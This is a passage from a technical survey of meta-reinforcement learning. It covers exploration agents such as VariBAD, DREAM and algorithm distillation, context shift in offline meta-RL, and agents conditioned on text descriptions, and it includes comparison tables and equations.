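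Zintgraf and colleagues hid a goal in a 5-by-5 grid and gave the agent 15 steps per episode. From the second episode on, an ideal searcher does as well as an agent that knows the goal. VariBAD reached this level in the third episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. In a second task, a simulated cheetah had to run at an unknown target speed. VariBAD adapted within the first episode, while PEARL performed well only from the third. The first few rewards reveal the target speed, but PEARL does not update its estimate until the episode ends.

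### Learning what is worth finding out

A policy that acts on its whole belief can in principle learn any search strategy, but training can get stuck. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a small simulated town. The agent knows its destination, and one of four coloured buses will take it close. It doesn't know which bus goes where, but a map shows all the routes. The agent has one episode to explore before its score counts, and the best use of this episode is to visit the map.

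Posterior sampling can't learn to visit the map, even with a perfect belief about the routes. Whatever the routes are, an agent that knows them takes the right bus without visiting the map. Posterior sampling guesses the routes and acts as if the guess were correct, so it never visits the map. VariBAD and two similar agents could have learned to visit it, but they ended up walking to their destination and ignoring both the map and the buses.

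Liu and colleagues trace this failure to a circular problem. Reading the map increases the agent's reward only if it already knows how to use the information. Early in training it doesn't, so it learns to do something else and then sees the map too rarely to learn how to use it. Similarly, a robot chef gains nothing by looking for ingredients until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

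Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle with the help of a number that identifies each training problem:

1. A network turns the number into a task representation h, and a policy learns to do the task given h. It doesn't have to explore, because the number already identifies the problem. A penalty on the amount of information in h removes details that don't improve the return, such as the colour of the walls.
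2. A second policy learns to explore. It earns a reward at each step for making h easier to predict from the run so far, minus a small charge for taking time.
3. In a new problem the number is useless. The agent explores for one episode, a decoder computes h from that run, and the first policy takes over.

DREAM learned to visit the map. In a kitchen problem, it looked into every fridge during the exploration episode and then fetched the right ingredients directly, earning 3.8 times the score of an agent trained only on its final score. In a three-dimensional world, it was the only agent that learned to walk around a barrier and read a sign. The kitchen test is weak evidence of how DREAM would do in very different kitchens, since the team trained on 63 arrangements of the same ingredients and held out one.

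The team also explains why this problem had not shown up on the usual benchmarks. On tasks like the cheetah's, the agent has nothing like a map to read, and trying one speed after another is already the best way to explore.

### Learning from a growing history

In-context reinforcement learning uses a transformer that chooses each action based on the history of its own attempts. Its weights stay fixed, and it keeps no separate belief about the task. Prompt-DT conditions on a demonstration in the same way, but in in-context reinforcement learning the agent generates the data itself.

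Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn many tasks separately and saved each complete learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

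where hₜ₋₁ is the history (not a task representation) and oₜ is what the agent currently observes. The recorded agents improve over time, so the transformer can predict their actions well only if it learns how they improve. In a new task it starts with an empty history and continues the pattern by getting better. It learned new tasks from less data than the original algorithm had needed. Training on expert runs alone worked poorly in a test with ten slot machines, since experts don't explore and the transformer had no exploration to copy.

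The history has to cover several episodes. In one test problem, the agent looks for an invisible goal in a dark room of 81 cells and has 20 steps per episode. It can visit at most 21 cells before it returns to the centre, so a complete search takes at least four episodes.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler training target. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives some recorded steps from a task and a current state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. When the recorded steps are too few to identify the task, the model spreads its prediction over the actions that would be best in different possible tasks. The team proved that, under certain conditions, drawing an action from this prediction is equivalent to posterior sampling. In a problem with five slot machines, the agent explored as well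 as hand-designed algorithms, although its training never rewarded exploration.

If the agent does behave like posterior sampling, it shares that method's weakness. It only picks actions that would be best in some possible task, so it never visits Liu's map, because doing so isn't the best action in any of them. A transformer trained on learning histories could do better if the algorithm it imitates had learned to use the map.

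The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also scales well. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a version with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robotics, driving and heating control, and tested it on 46 new tasks. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well with an empty history as with expert demonstrations. On robot-arm tasks where only the position of the goal was new, it reached 85 percent of the expert's score without demonstrations, slightly better than a competing agent that had received 100 expert episodes.

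The robot-arm result is good evidence that exploration can replace demonstrations. The result for the eight domains is harder to interpret. On training tasks from four of them, the agent was close to the expert's level in its first episode, so it may have had little to find out. Demonstrations did help in the two domains with new kinds of tasks for robot arms and robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that their agent's ability to explore is still limited.

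Long histories require a lot of computation, because the amount a transformer needs grows with the square of their length. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) compresses older steps into a fixed-size memory, and its agent generally matches or beats the original method. *METTA* (2026) also uses a learned memory. Its agent finds the target speed in the first episode, and when searching a maze, it retraces less of its route than competing agents do.

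The table gives the number of episodes that different agents needed in a new task.

| Problem | Agent | Performs well | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | VariBAD | In the 1st episode | Zintgraf and colleagues |
| Target speed | PEARL | From the 3rd episode | Zintgraf and colleagues |
| Hidden goal in a 5 × 5 grid | VariBAD | From the 3rd episode | Zintgraf and colleagues |
| Hidden goal in a 5 × 5 grid | Posterior sampling | After 6 episodes | Zintgraf and colleagues |
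| Hidden goal on a semicircle | PEARL | After about 5 episodes | Rakelly and colleagues |
| Unknown bus routes, with a map | DREAM | After 1 exploration episode | Liu and colleagues |

These numbers don't include the agents' training on many related tasks. The gains are smaller on harder problems. *VLRLA* (2026) applied the idea to a large robot model, using learning histories from six simulated tasks. This raised the success rate by 17.6 percentage points on those tasks and by 7.3 points on six new ones.

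### Games without instructions

General-purpose language models now explore unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. The main test is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of available actions, and it has to work out what the actions do and how to win without being told the rules or the goal. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an agent gets credit only for levels it completes, and it loses credit if it takes more actions than people do. A score of 100 percent means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time.

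*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent by July. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) had already used its own harness to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent.

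Much of this improvement came from better use of past trials. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model tripled its score once it could keep its previous reasoning and compress long histories. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write the suspected rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In effect, the model updates a belief about the rules, but the belief is a written hypothesis instead of a list of probabilities.

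Reading the grid may also have been part of the difficulty. When *DiG-bench* (2026) translated five of the games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro won all of them in about as many steps as people took.

Meta-RL can also make language models better at exploring. Earlier studies found that without such training, models often explore inconsistently even in simple slot-machine problems. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), which cites those studies, trained a model across several episodes of each task. The model then matched GPT-5.2 in environments that were not part of its training.

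These results weaken the objection that exploration takes too many trials, at least for games that an agent can restart at no cost.

### Somebody has to supply the reward

All of these agents depend on feedback that the new environment already provides. Rakelly and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't know the reward function but can sample it by acting. The cheetah therefore uses its first steps to work out a number that the programmer already knew.

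*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* points out that the researcher usually designs the tasks and so has a short specification of each one, such as the position of the goal. Humplik's team used these specifications as the correct answers when training its belief network. This worked better than using the tasks' index numbers, probably because similar tasks have similar specifications.

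Even the games without instructions contain a specification, because a programmer had to write the winning conditions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that the only feedback is the completion of a level, which happens when the agent meets those unknown conditions. An agent making soup in a kitchen gets no comparable signal when the soup is right.

Agents adapt less well without rewards. The *VLRLA* experiment included a competing method that learned from the same robot data without the rewards. It did worse than the full method on three of the six new tasks and equally well on the other three.

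The requirement matters less when the goal stays the same and only the surroundings change. A heating controller meant to keep the energy bill low can use the same reward in every building that has a meter. In Liu's kitchen, the agent knows the recipe and explores only to find the ingredients. A customer who doesn't know where they are couldn't describe that part of the task.

A person can also supply the reward by judging the results. Someone who can't put into words how firm a massage should be can still press a button when it feels right. But that person has to be present for every attempt, and if there are 100 equally likely possibilities and each judgment is only a yes or no, finding the right one takes about 50 attempts on average. A language model can write a reward function from a sentence, but this requires someone to describe the task first.

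### Trials that cannot be undone

An agent that needs (K + 1)/2 tries on average fails (K − 1)/2 times before it succeeds. In a simulator, these failures waste only computing time. Zintgraf and colleagues name healthcare and education as fields where performance during learning matters, and there is a documented example in medicine of the harm a failed trial can do.

In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues published a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborn babies whose lungs were failing. The doctors assigned each baby's treatment at random, but after every result they shifted the odds towards the treatment that was doing better. This method resembles posterior sampling with two actions. The first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received the conventional treatment and died. The odds then strongly favoured ECMO. Eleven babies in total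 received it, and all survived.

The method kept deaths low, but it collected almost no evidence about the conventional treatment. Critics argued that a single case proved little, and doctors at Harvard ran a second trial, published in 1989, in which four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died. An agent that avoids harmful trials faces the same trade-off, because it stays uncertain about the options it avoids.

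Much of the theory assumes that trials are reversible. Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM can find the best strategy if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that no action makes part of it permanently unreachable. They note that more exploration episodes can replace this assumption, and DREAM also did well in test problems that violate it. But each of those episodes started from a fresh copy of the environment, whereas a jar broken in a real kitchen would still be broken in the next episode.

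## Why exploration is harder for agents trained on recorded data

Most of the exploring agents described above could practise exploring during training, but an offline meta-RL agent can't, because it learns only from recorded runs of other policies. It learns to compute the task representation h from those runs, but in a new task it has to compute h from its own first trials, which may look quite different. Researchers call this mismatch context shift, because the context is the data from which the agent computes h.

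### How an agent misreads its own trials

*Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that starts at the centre of a semicircle and has to reach a goal on its edge. The reward at each step is the negative distance to the goal. The recorded runs for each training task come from a policy that had already learned that task, so they head straight for the goal. On this data, the encoder (the network that computes h) can therefore identify the task from either the rewards or the direction the robot moved.

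In a new task, the agent's direction of travel doesn't indicate where the goal is. The agent doesn't know the goal, so it draws an h at random, as PEARL does, and acts on it. Suppose this sends it left when the goal is on the right. An encoder that relies on direction instead of rewards will infer a goal on the left, even though the rewards collected on the way show that this is wrong. The agent will then go left again when its score counts.

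Gao and colleagues measured the loss in performance by testing trained agents twice, first with recorded runs of the test task as context and then with the agents' own exploration. One agent used FOCAL, a 2021 method that trains the encoder to give similar vectors to runs of the same task and different vectors to runs of different tasks. Its return fell from −4.4 to −14.9 on the semicircle and from −45.7 to −69.5 on the cheetah's target speeds. The return of an offline version of PEARL fell from −5.1 to −17.8 on the semicircle and from −123.0 to −162.8 on the cheetah's target speeds.

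Pong, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, found the same effect in the simulated ant that has to walk in a set direction. The ant walked in many directions when the encoder received recorded runs from different tasks, but only up and to the left when the encoder received the ant's own exploratory runs. The policy was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from h. As an example of a subtler mismatch, Pong and colleagues describe recordings in which a person steers a robot smoothly by remote control. A learned policy may jitter, which needn't stop it from exploring but can confuse an encoder that has only processed smooth movements.

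Many published tests don't measure this loss because they give the agent recorded runs of the test task. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) still tests agents this way. Gao and colleagues call this approach impractical because such recordings are extremely hard to get for a really new task.

### Recordings that fit more than one explanation

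Sometimes the recordings lack the information the encoder needs. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2021) calls this problem MDP ambiguity, after the Markov decision process that defines each task.

A corridor with two ends is enough to show it. In task L there is a reward of 1 at the left end, and in task R there is a reward of 1 at the right end. The recorded agents have already learned their tasks, so they always go to the correct end:

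| | Recordings of task L | Recordings of task R |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the left end | Reward 1 | None |
| Visits to the right end | None | Reward 1 |

All of these recordings could have come from a single corridor with rewards at both ends. An encoder can tell task L from task R only by the direction of travel, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't change that. If a new agent goes left and finds no reward, it should conclude that it is in task R. But every recorded visit ends in a reward, so the encoder never learned what a missing reward indicates, and the direction of travel suggests task L.

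Dorfman and colleagues observed this mistake on a version of the semicircle with sparse rewards. Their agent came to believe the reward was at the first point it visited on the edge.

They also prove that the ambiguity cannot arise if, for every pair of tasks, some state and action appears in the recordings of both and leads to a different reward or next state in each. The corridor fails this condition, but the cheetah's speed problem should meet it because the reward depends on the target at every step. The losses that Gao and colleagues measured on the cheetah therefore probably arise because the encoder relies on a shortcut, not because the recordings lack the necessary information.

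One way to meet the condition is to run each recorded policy in the other training tasks too. The policy from task L would then also go left in task R, where its recorded reward would be 0. This requires new data, unless the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward formulas are known. In that case, a program can copy a run from one task and replace its rewards with those that another task would have given. Dorfman and colleagues call this reward relabelling.

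With relabelled data, the agent learned to search along the semicircle in its first episode and go straight to the goal in the second. This way of exploring was rare in its data, because the recorded agents had mostly gone straight to their own goals. It also outperformed a PEARL agent that had trained by interacting with the environment. Without relabelling, the agent did badly on the sparse-reward problems. On the cheetah task, relabelling made little difference, as the theory predicts.

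The variety of the recordings also matters. When a simulated ant had to find a goal on a semicircle, the agent's return was 172 when the recorded runs started from all over the area and 99 when they all started from the same place. A more cautious offline learning algorithm raised the return by only 4 to 14.

Dorfman and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the reward formulas are known, since a designer normally uses the reward to specify the task. Gao and colleagues object that the formulas are information beyond the recordings. The objection is strongest where people scored the runs by hand, because their scores are in the data but there is no formula that a program could apply to other runs.

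### Mutual information between representation and task

A task representation should contain as much information about the task as possible. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(Z; M) = H(M) − H(M | Z)

Here M is the task and Z is its representation, the h of earlier sections treated as a random variable. H(M) is the uncertainty about the task before Z is known, in bits, and H(M | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With two equally likely tasks, H(M) is 1 bit. The mutual information between M and Z is then 1 bit if the representation always identifies the task, and 0 if it is unrelated to the task.

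In the corridor recordings, an encoder that registers only the direction of travel reaches the full 1 bit of mutual information. In a new task, the same encoder provides 0 bits, because the agent picks its first direction without knowing the task. An encoder with high mutual information on recorded data may therefore still fail when the agent explores.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call their framework UNICORN. They split each recorded step into behaviour B, meaning the state and action, and feedback F, meaning the reward and next state. They then prove that, up to a constant,

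I(Z; F | B) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; F | B) + I(Z; B)

I(Z; F | B) is the information that Z contains about the feedback when the behaviour is known. I(Z; B) is the information it contains about the behaviour, which the shortcut relies on. For the direction encoder in the corridor, I(Z; B) is 1 bit and I(Z; F | B) is 0, because every recorded visit earned the same reward. If relabelling makes both directions equally common in both tasks, then for an encoder that reads the reward correctly, I(Z; B) is 0 and I(Z; F | B) is 1 bit, so the two bounds both equal 1 bit.

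According to Li and colleagues, earlier methods had been optimising parts of this inequality without being designed around it:

- FOCAL maximises the upper bound, so it can improve its training score by encoding behaviour.
- CORRO, from 2022, maximises the lower bound. It trains the encoder to distinguish a real step from artificial ones with the same state and action but another task's reward and next state.
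- CSRO, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, optimises a mixture of the two.

A mixture makes sense because behaviour isn't always misleading. If the tasks differ in their dynamics, for example because one has stronger wind, the states contain information about the task.

### Removing the behaviour from the representation

CSRO changes both the training of the encoder and the way the agent explores. In training, it maximises the information about the task by using FOCAL's objective, and it minimises the information about states and actions by adding a penalty:

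λ · E[ log q(hᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − log q(hⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The extra network q predicts h from a state and action alone. The penalty is large when q assigns a much higher likelihood to the vector from the same step, hᵢ, than to a vector hⱼ from another step. While q learns to make better predictions, the encoder learns to produce vectors that q can't predict. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

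In a new task, the agent starts with random actions instead of acting on a random guess about the task. It then computes h from what it has observed and updates h after every further step. Once it has collected enough context, it computes a final h for the scored run. The random actions matter because they don't favour any particular task. They are also informative on these two problems because every step returns a useful reward.

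Gao and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table shows average returns on unseen tasks.

| Method | Context | Semicircle | Cheetah's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | Recorded runs of the test task | −4.4 | −45.7 |
| FOCAL | Own exploration | −14.9 | −69.5 |
| FOCAL | Own exploration with a random start | −11.8 | −60.9 |
| CSRO | Own exploration | −9.2 | −68.5 |
| CSRO | Own exploration with a random start | −6.4 | −48.4 |

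Measured against FOCAL's two scores, the complete method recovers 81 percent of the loss on the semicircle and 89 percent on the cheetah. The new training objective alone recovers about half of the loss on the semicircle but almost nothing on the cheetah, where the random start is essential. But a random start lowered one competing method's cheetah return from −56.1 to −90.1. With sparse rewards, a few random actions near the starting point would probably reveal nothing.

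In a different test, Li and colleagues compared context from a policy that had learned the test task with context from policies saved at every stage of training on any of the tasks. They also built their own method from the UNICORN framework, which combines FOCAL's objective with a decoder that must predict the reward and next state from h, the state and the action.

| Method | Forwards or backwards, matching context | Forwards or backwards, shifted context | Target speed, matching context | Target speed, shifted context |
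|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1,186 | 861 | −22 | −97 |
| CORRO | 704 | 245 | −37 | −112 |
| CSRO | 1,180 | 458 | −28 | −102 |
| UNICORN | 1,307 | 1,296 | −22 | −94 |
| Prompt-DT | 1,176 | −25 | −118 | −249 |

When the cheetah has to run either forwards or backwards, shifted context barely lowers UNICORN's return but reduces Prompt-DT's to about zero. This is what one would expect if Prompt-DT copied the direction in its prompt and about half of the prompts showed the wrong one. The transformer itself isn't the cause, since a Decision Transformer scored 1,186 with shifted context when Li and colleagues gave it their learned task representation instead of a raw prompt.

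On target speeds, however, UNICORN is only 3 points better than FOCAL, which loses 75. The theory also suggests that CORRO should be more robust than FOCAL because it maximises the lower bound, but with shifted context it scores lower on five of the study's six problems. Li and colleagues suspect that CORRO has trouble generating good artificial steps, at least on some kinds of data. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain how a better representation leads to higher returns. *Scrutinize What We Ignore* describes this link as an intuition that most earlier methods rely on.

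### Practice without rewards

Pong and colleagues address context shift by letting the agent practise. After offline training, it can act in the environment, but nobody has to reward these extra runs. The method has four steps:

1. During offline training, a decoder learns to predict the recorded rewards from the state, the action and h.
2. The agent then explores the environment and records its own runs without rewards.
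3. A program picks the recordings of a training task at random, computes h from them, and uses the decoder to give the new run the rewards it would probably have earned in that task.
4. The policy trains on the new runs with these artificial rewards. The encoder and the decoder no longer change.

The policy thus learns to act on representations computed from its own exploration. The same shift doesn't affect the decoder, because its input h is always computed from the original recordings. The decoder still has to predict rewards for unfamiliar states and actions, but Pong and colleagues expect this to be easier than choosing good actions in those states.

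The six test problems included a robot arm that has to press buttons, open drawers and move objects. On all six, the method performed nearly as well as an agent that received true rewards throughout its practice. After the extra practice, the ant walked in many directions whether its context came from recordings or from its own runs. The method also beat two earlier offline methods on nearly every problem, but those had no extra practice and were designed for much larger datasets.

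Learned rewards wouldn't solve the corridor problem. Every recorded visit to either end earned a reward of 1, so the decoder might well predict a 1 at the right end for task L too. The robot-arm recordings were more varied. A script performed tasks at random, often not the one being rewarded, and the robot succeeded in only 46 percent of its runs. Dorfman and colleagues recommend collecting similar data.

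This approach gives up the main attraction of offline training, because the agent has to act in the environment before it is ready. The agent still needs a few runs with real rewards in the new task.

### Better predictions in 2026

Recent methods focus more on predicting what the environment will do. UNICORN's decoder predicts only one step ahead. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) consider this too short to capture some differences between tasks, so they train the encoder together with a world model that predicts several steps ahead, using a compressed version of the state.

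They also derive a limit on how far the value that the model predicts for a policy can be from its true value:

error ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · R_max · ε_P / (1 − γ)²

ε_R is the error in predicted rewards, ε_P is the error in predicted transitions, and R_max is the largest possible reward. Each of the two errors is the sum of three parts, which come from compressing the state, from flaws in the world model and from inferring the wrong task. Suppose the first two parts are zero but a wrong h shifts the predicted reward by 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the predicted value can then be wrong by as much as 0.1/0.01 = 10. Nakhaei and colleagues report significantly better generalization on three groups of simulated control problems.

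*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a world model to compute h, and trains the policy on runs that the model generates. To keep the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, it lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't cover. The paper reports better results than earlier methods when rewards are sparse and when tasks fall outside the training range. Practising in a world model is safer than practising in the real environment, but a world model can't recover information that is missing from the recordings. A model trained on the corridor data would have no evidence of what happens at the left end in task R.

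### Descriptions don't depend on the agent's trials

An agent that receives a description doesn't have this problem, because the context doesn't come from its own behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues tell the cheetah to run at 2.3 metres per second, the text encoder computes the same h however badly the cheetah runs. Even the shortcut would be harmless in the corridor, because if training links the words "go to the left end" to runs that go left, an agent that receives those words will correctly go left.

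The description can still be worded differently from those used in training, so the text encoder might compute a different vector for the same task. But a developer can check for this before running the agent by encoding several wordings of the same instruction and comparing the vectors.

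## Matching task descriptions with recorded behaviour

An ordinary language model learns only from text, so its text encoder gives similar vectors to sentences that look alike. "Run at 2.3" and "run at 0.5" differ by one number, but a cheetah has to move very differently to follow them. A policy needs vectors that differ when the required behaviour differs. Text-to-Decision Agent (T2DA), which Zhang and colleagues tested on the cheetah problem above, learns such vectors by matching descriptions with recordings of the same task.

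Training has three stages. First, a trajectory encoder learns to turn each recorded run into a vector that identifies the task. A text encoder then learns to give the task's description a similar vector. Finally, a policy learns to act on the text vector.

### A vector for each recorded run

The trajectory encoder reads a whole run τ, including its rewards, and outputs a vector z of 256 numbers. A decoder receives z and has to predict the rewards and next states in a different run of the same task, τ*. Training minimises

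Σₜ [ (r*ₜ − R(s*ₜ, a*ₜ; z))² + ‖s*ₜ₊₁ − T(s*ₜ, a*ₜ; z)‖² ]

averaged over many pairs of runs. The starred values come from τ*, and R and T are the decoder's networks for rewards and next states.

The decoder predicts a different run of the same task, τ*, so z must contain what all runs of the task have in common, which is how the environment responds and what it rewards. If the decoder had to predict τ itself, z could hold a compressed copy of that run, and the error would fall without the encoder having identified the task. Suppose τ shows a cheetah running steadily at its target of 2.3 metres per second, while τ* comes from an earlier stage of training, when the cheetah managed only 1.0. The reward in τ* is about −1.3 per step, and the decoder can predict this only if z contains the target speed. *Text-to-3D Policy* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution with robot arms,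 always having the decoder predict a reward from outside the stretch that the encoder has read.

### Pairing runs with sentences

The second stage copies the method of CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that learned to pick out which caption belongs to which image. T2DA replaces the images with runs. A program draws N runs together with their descriptions and computes a score sᵢⱼ for every combination of run i and description j. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, multiplied by a learned scale factor. Training minimises the contrastive loss

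−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp sᵢⱼ ) + log( exp sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp sⱼᵢ ) ]

The first logarithm is for choosing the right description for run i, and the other is for choosing the right run for description i.

For example, suppose a run at 2.3 metres per second scores 4 with its own description, 3 with the description for 2.1 and 1 with the description for 0.5. The right description gets a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³ + e¹), or about 71 percent. If training lowers the score for 2.1 from 3 to 1, the probability rises to 91 percent.

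The loss treats 2.1 and 0.5 as equally wrong for this run, so it gives the text encoder no direct signal that 2.1 is the nearer speed. That information has to come from the trajectory vectors, whose arrangement is based on rewards and physics. Zhang and colleagues freeze the trajectory encoder during this stage and adjust only the text encoder, so the text vectors have to match that arrangement. In two-dimensional plots of the text vectors, the cheetah's speeds lie along a line from slow to fast, and the ant's directions form a closed loop in the right order. A new speed should therefore get a vector between those of its neighbours.

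The text vectors reflect the differences between tasks only approximately. Yang and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well the vectors preserve the differences between held-out instructions for reaching, pushing and opening a door. The correlation was 0.37 for an unmodified language model and 0.59 after CLIP-style alignment. It rose to 0.72 when they also matched individual words with individual parts of a run, because averaging over a whole sentence can obscure the one word or number that matters. Bighashdel and Luck were concerned that descriptions differing only in a goal parameter might get almost the same vector in TeNet, so they added a loss term that pushes the vectors of different descriptions apart.

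### From the sentence to an action

Zhang and colleagues built two policies that use the text vector as their task representation h. T2DA-T is a Decision Transformer that places h before the agent's recent history, where Prompt-DT places a segment of a demonstration. T2DA-D is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in 20 rounds to produce a plan of states and actions, which covers the next 50 steps for the cheetah. The agent carries out the first action and then plans again.

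Like Prompt-DT, T2DA-T needs rewards during the run to update its target return, so somebody still has to program the reward for a new task even though the agent gets its instructions in words. In principle, T2DA-T could also use these rewards to work out the task, as an exploring agent does.

The encoders took about half an hour to train on one consumer graphics card, and each policy took between half an hour and three hours. These times don't include training the separate policies that produced the recordings.

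### Results on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues used 50 tasks, 45 for training and five for testing, in each of three problems: the cheetah's speed, the ant's direction and Point-Robot, a navigation problem where a point has 20 steps to reach a position on a plane. They also used robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, 18 of them for training. They report four test tasks for this benchmark in the text but list six.

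The table shows average returns on the test tasks after training on mixed data, which consists of runs by policies saved at every stage of training. BC-Z and BAKU are imitation methods that also receive the description. AD is Algorithm Distillation. CSRO and UNICORN, from the previous section, infer the task from the agent's own runs.

| Agent | Gets the description | Navigation | Cheetah's speed | Ant's direction | Robot arm |
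|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2DA-T | Yes | −7.2 | −70 | 970 | 1,275 |
| T2DA-D | Yes | −8.4 | −60 | 571 | 1,376 |
| BAKU | Yes | −16.4 | −105 | 787 | 1,188 |
| BC-Z | Yes | −15.5 | −107 | 700 | 1,054 |
| UNICORN | No | −11.4 | −94 | 407 | 755 |
| CSRO | No | −13.7 | −93 | 317 | 1,005 |
| AD | No | −15.8 | −108 | 269 | 921 |

One version of T2DA comes first on every problem. On the ant problem, the four agents given descriptions take the top four places. But a description is of little use to an agent that can't connect it with behaviour. On navigation and the cheetah's speed, BAKU and BC-Z did worse than UNICORN and CSRO, even though the descriptions given to BAKU and BC-Z contained the exact target, while UNICORN and CSRO had to infer it from rewards.

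The choice of policy also matters a great deal. T2DA-T and T2DA-D use the same text vectors, but one scores 970 on the ant problem and the other scores 571, below both BAKU and BC-Z.

The navigation scores are hard to interpret because the goals were probably further away than Zhang and colleagues report. They place the goals in a square that extends 0.5 in each direction from the origin, where the agent starts. The average distance to such a goal is 0.38, so an agent that never moved would lose about 7.7 points in 20 steps, hardly more than T2DA-T lost. Even with the goal in a corner, it would lose only 14 points, which is less than BC-Z, BAKU and AD lost on average. Zhao and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, give an example with the goal at (−0.75, 0.93), well outside this square.

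### Most of the gain comes from having text

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their system one after another. These are the returns on the ant problem:

| Version | T2DA-T | T2DA-D |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 243 | 135 |
| Text vectors from an unmodified language model | 792 | 514 |
| Aligned text, but no separate training for the trajectory encoder | 891 | 544 |
| Complete system | 963 | 568 |

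The complete T2DA-T system scores 721 points more than the version without text. Adding unaligned text accounts for 76 percent of this difference, aligning the text accounts for 14 percent, and pretraining the trajectory encoder accounts for 10 percent. In T2DA-D, adding unaligned text accounts for 88 percent of the corresponding difference.

The version without text isn't told which way to walk, and observing its rewards evidently doesn't help it much. The first 550 points therefore come mostly from being given the direction, and any other signal that revealed it might have worked as well. T2DA's own method accounts for the improvement from 792 to 963, or 22 percent. This is still substantial, since without it T2DA-T would be about level with BAKU.

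The order of the stages also matters. When the team trained the trajectory and text encoders together, the robot-arm return fell from 1,275 to 1,008, and training the policy at the same time lowered it to 817. If both encoders can change, they can satisfy the contrastive loss by producing matching but arbitrary vectors that contain no information about the physics.

Zhao and colleagues trained their system, Contrastive Task-Aware Decision Transformer (CoTA-DT), on the contrastive loss and the prediction losses at the same time instead of in separate stages. They also added a network that predicts the total remaining reward. But they trained the trajectory encoder for ten rounds before introducing the text, and starting with both at once lowered performance on the navigation problem by about 1.5 points.

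### Descriptions that include the quality of a run

In T2DA's data, every run of a task has the same description, whether the cheetah ran well or fell over. *Decision Transformers As Zero-Shot Learners via Text-Behavior Alignment* (Zhang, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) introduces Text-Guided Decision Transformer (TG-DT), which gives each run its own description. A program fills in a template with the task's name and purpose, the environment, the usual length and return of a good run, and the return of this run.

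TG-DT uses a contrastive loss like T2DA's, but adds a matching loss. A third encoder reads a description and a run together, so that it can compare individual words with individual steps, and outputs a score m. With y = 1 for a true pair and y = 0 for a false one, the loss is

−[ y log σ(m) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(m)) ]

where σ converts the score into a probability. Some of the false pairs are difficult on purpose. For example, the program might combine a description of a run at 2.3 metres per second that earned −20 with another run from the same task that earned −120. The target speed is the same, so the encoder has to notice the difference in quality.

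The policy is a Decision Transformer that also receives the description. The system is trained on all three losses together. For a new task, the developer fills in the template with the return of a good run, estimated from the training tasks, so the description indicates both what to do and how well to do it.

Zhang, Martinez and colleagues also tested each loss separately. The returns match those they report for expert data:

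| Version | Forwards or backwards | Cheetah's speed | Ant's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 859 | −55.7 | 134 |
| Contrastive loss only | 875 | −46.6 | 299 |
| Matching loss only | 937 | −24.6 | 322 |
| Both losses | 958 | −21.4 | 383 |

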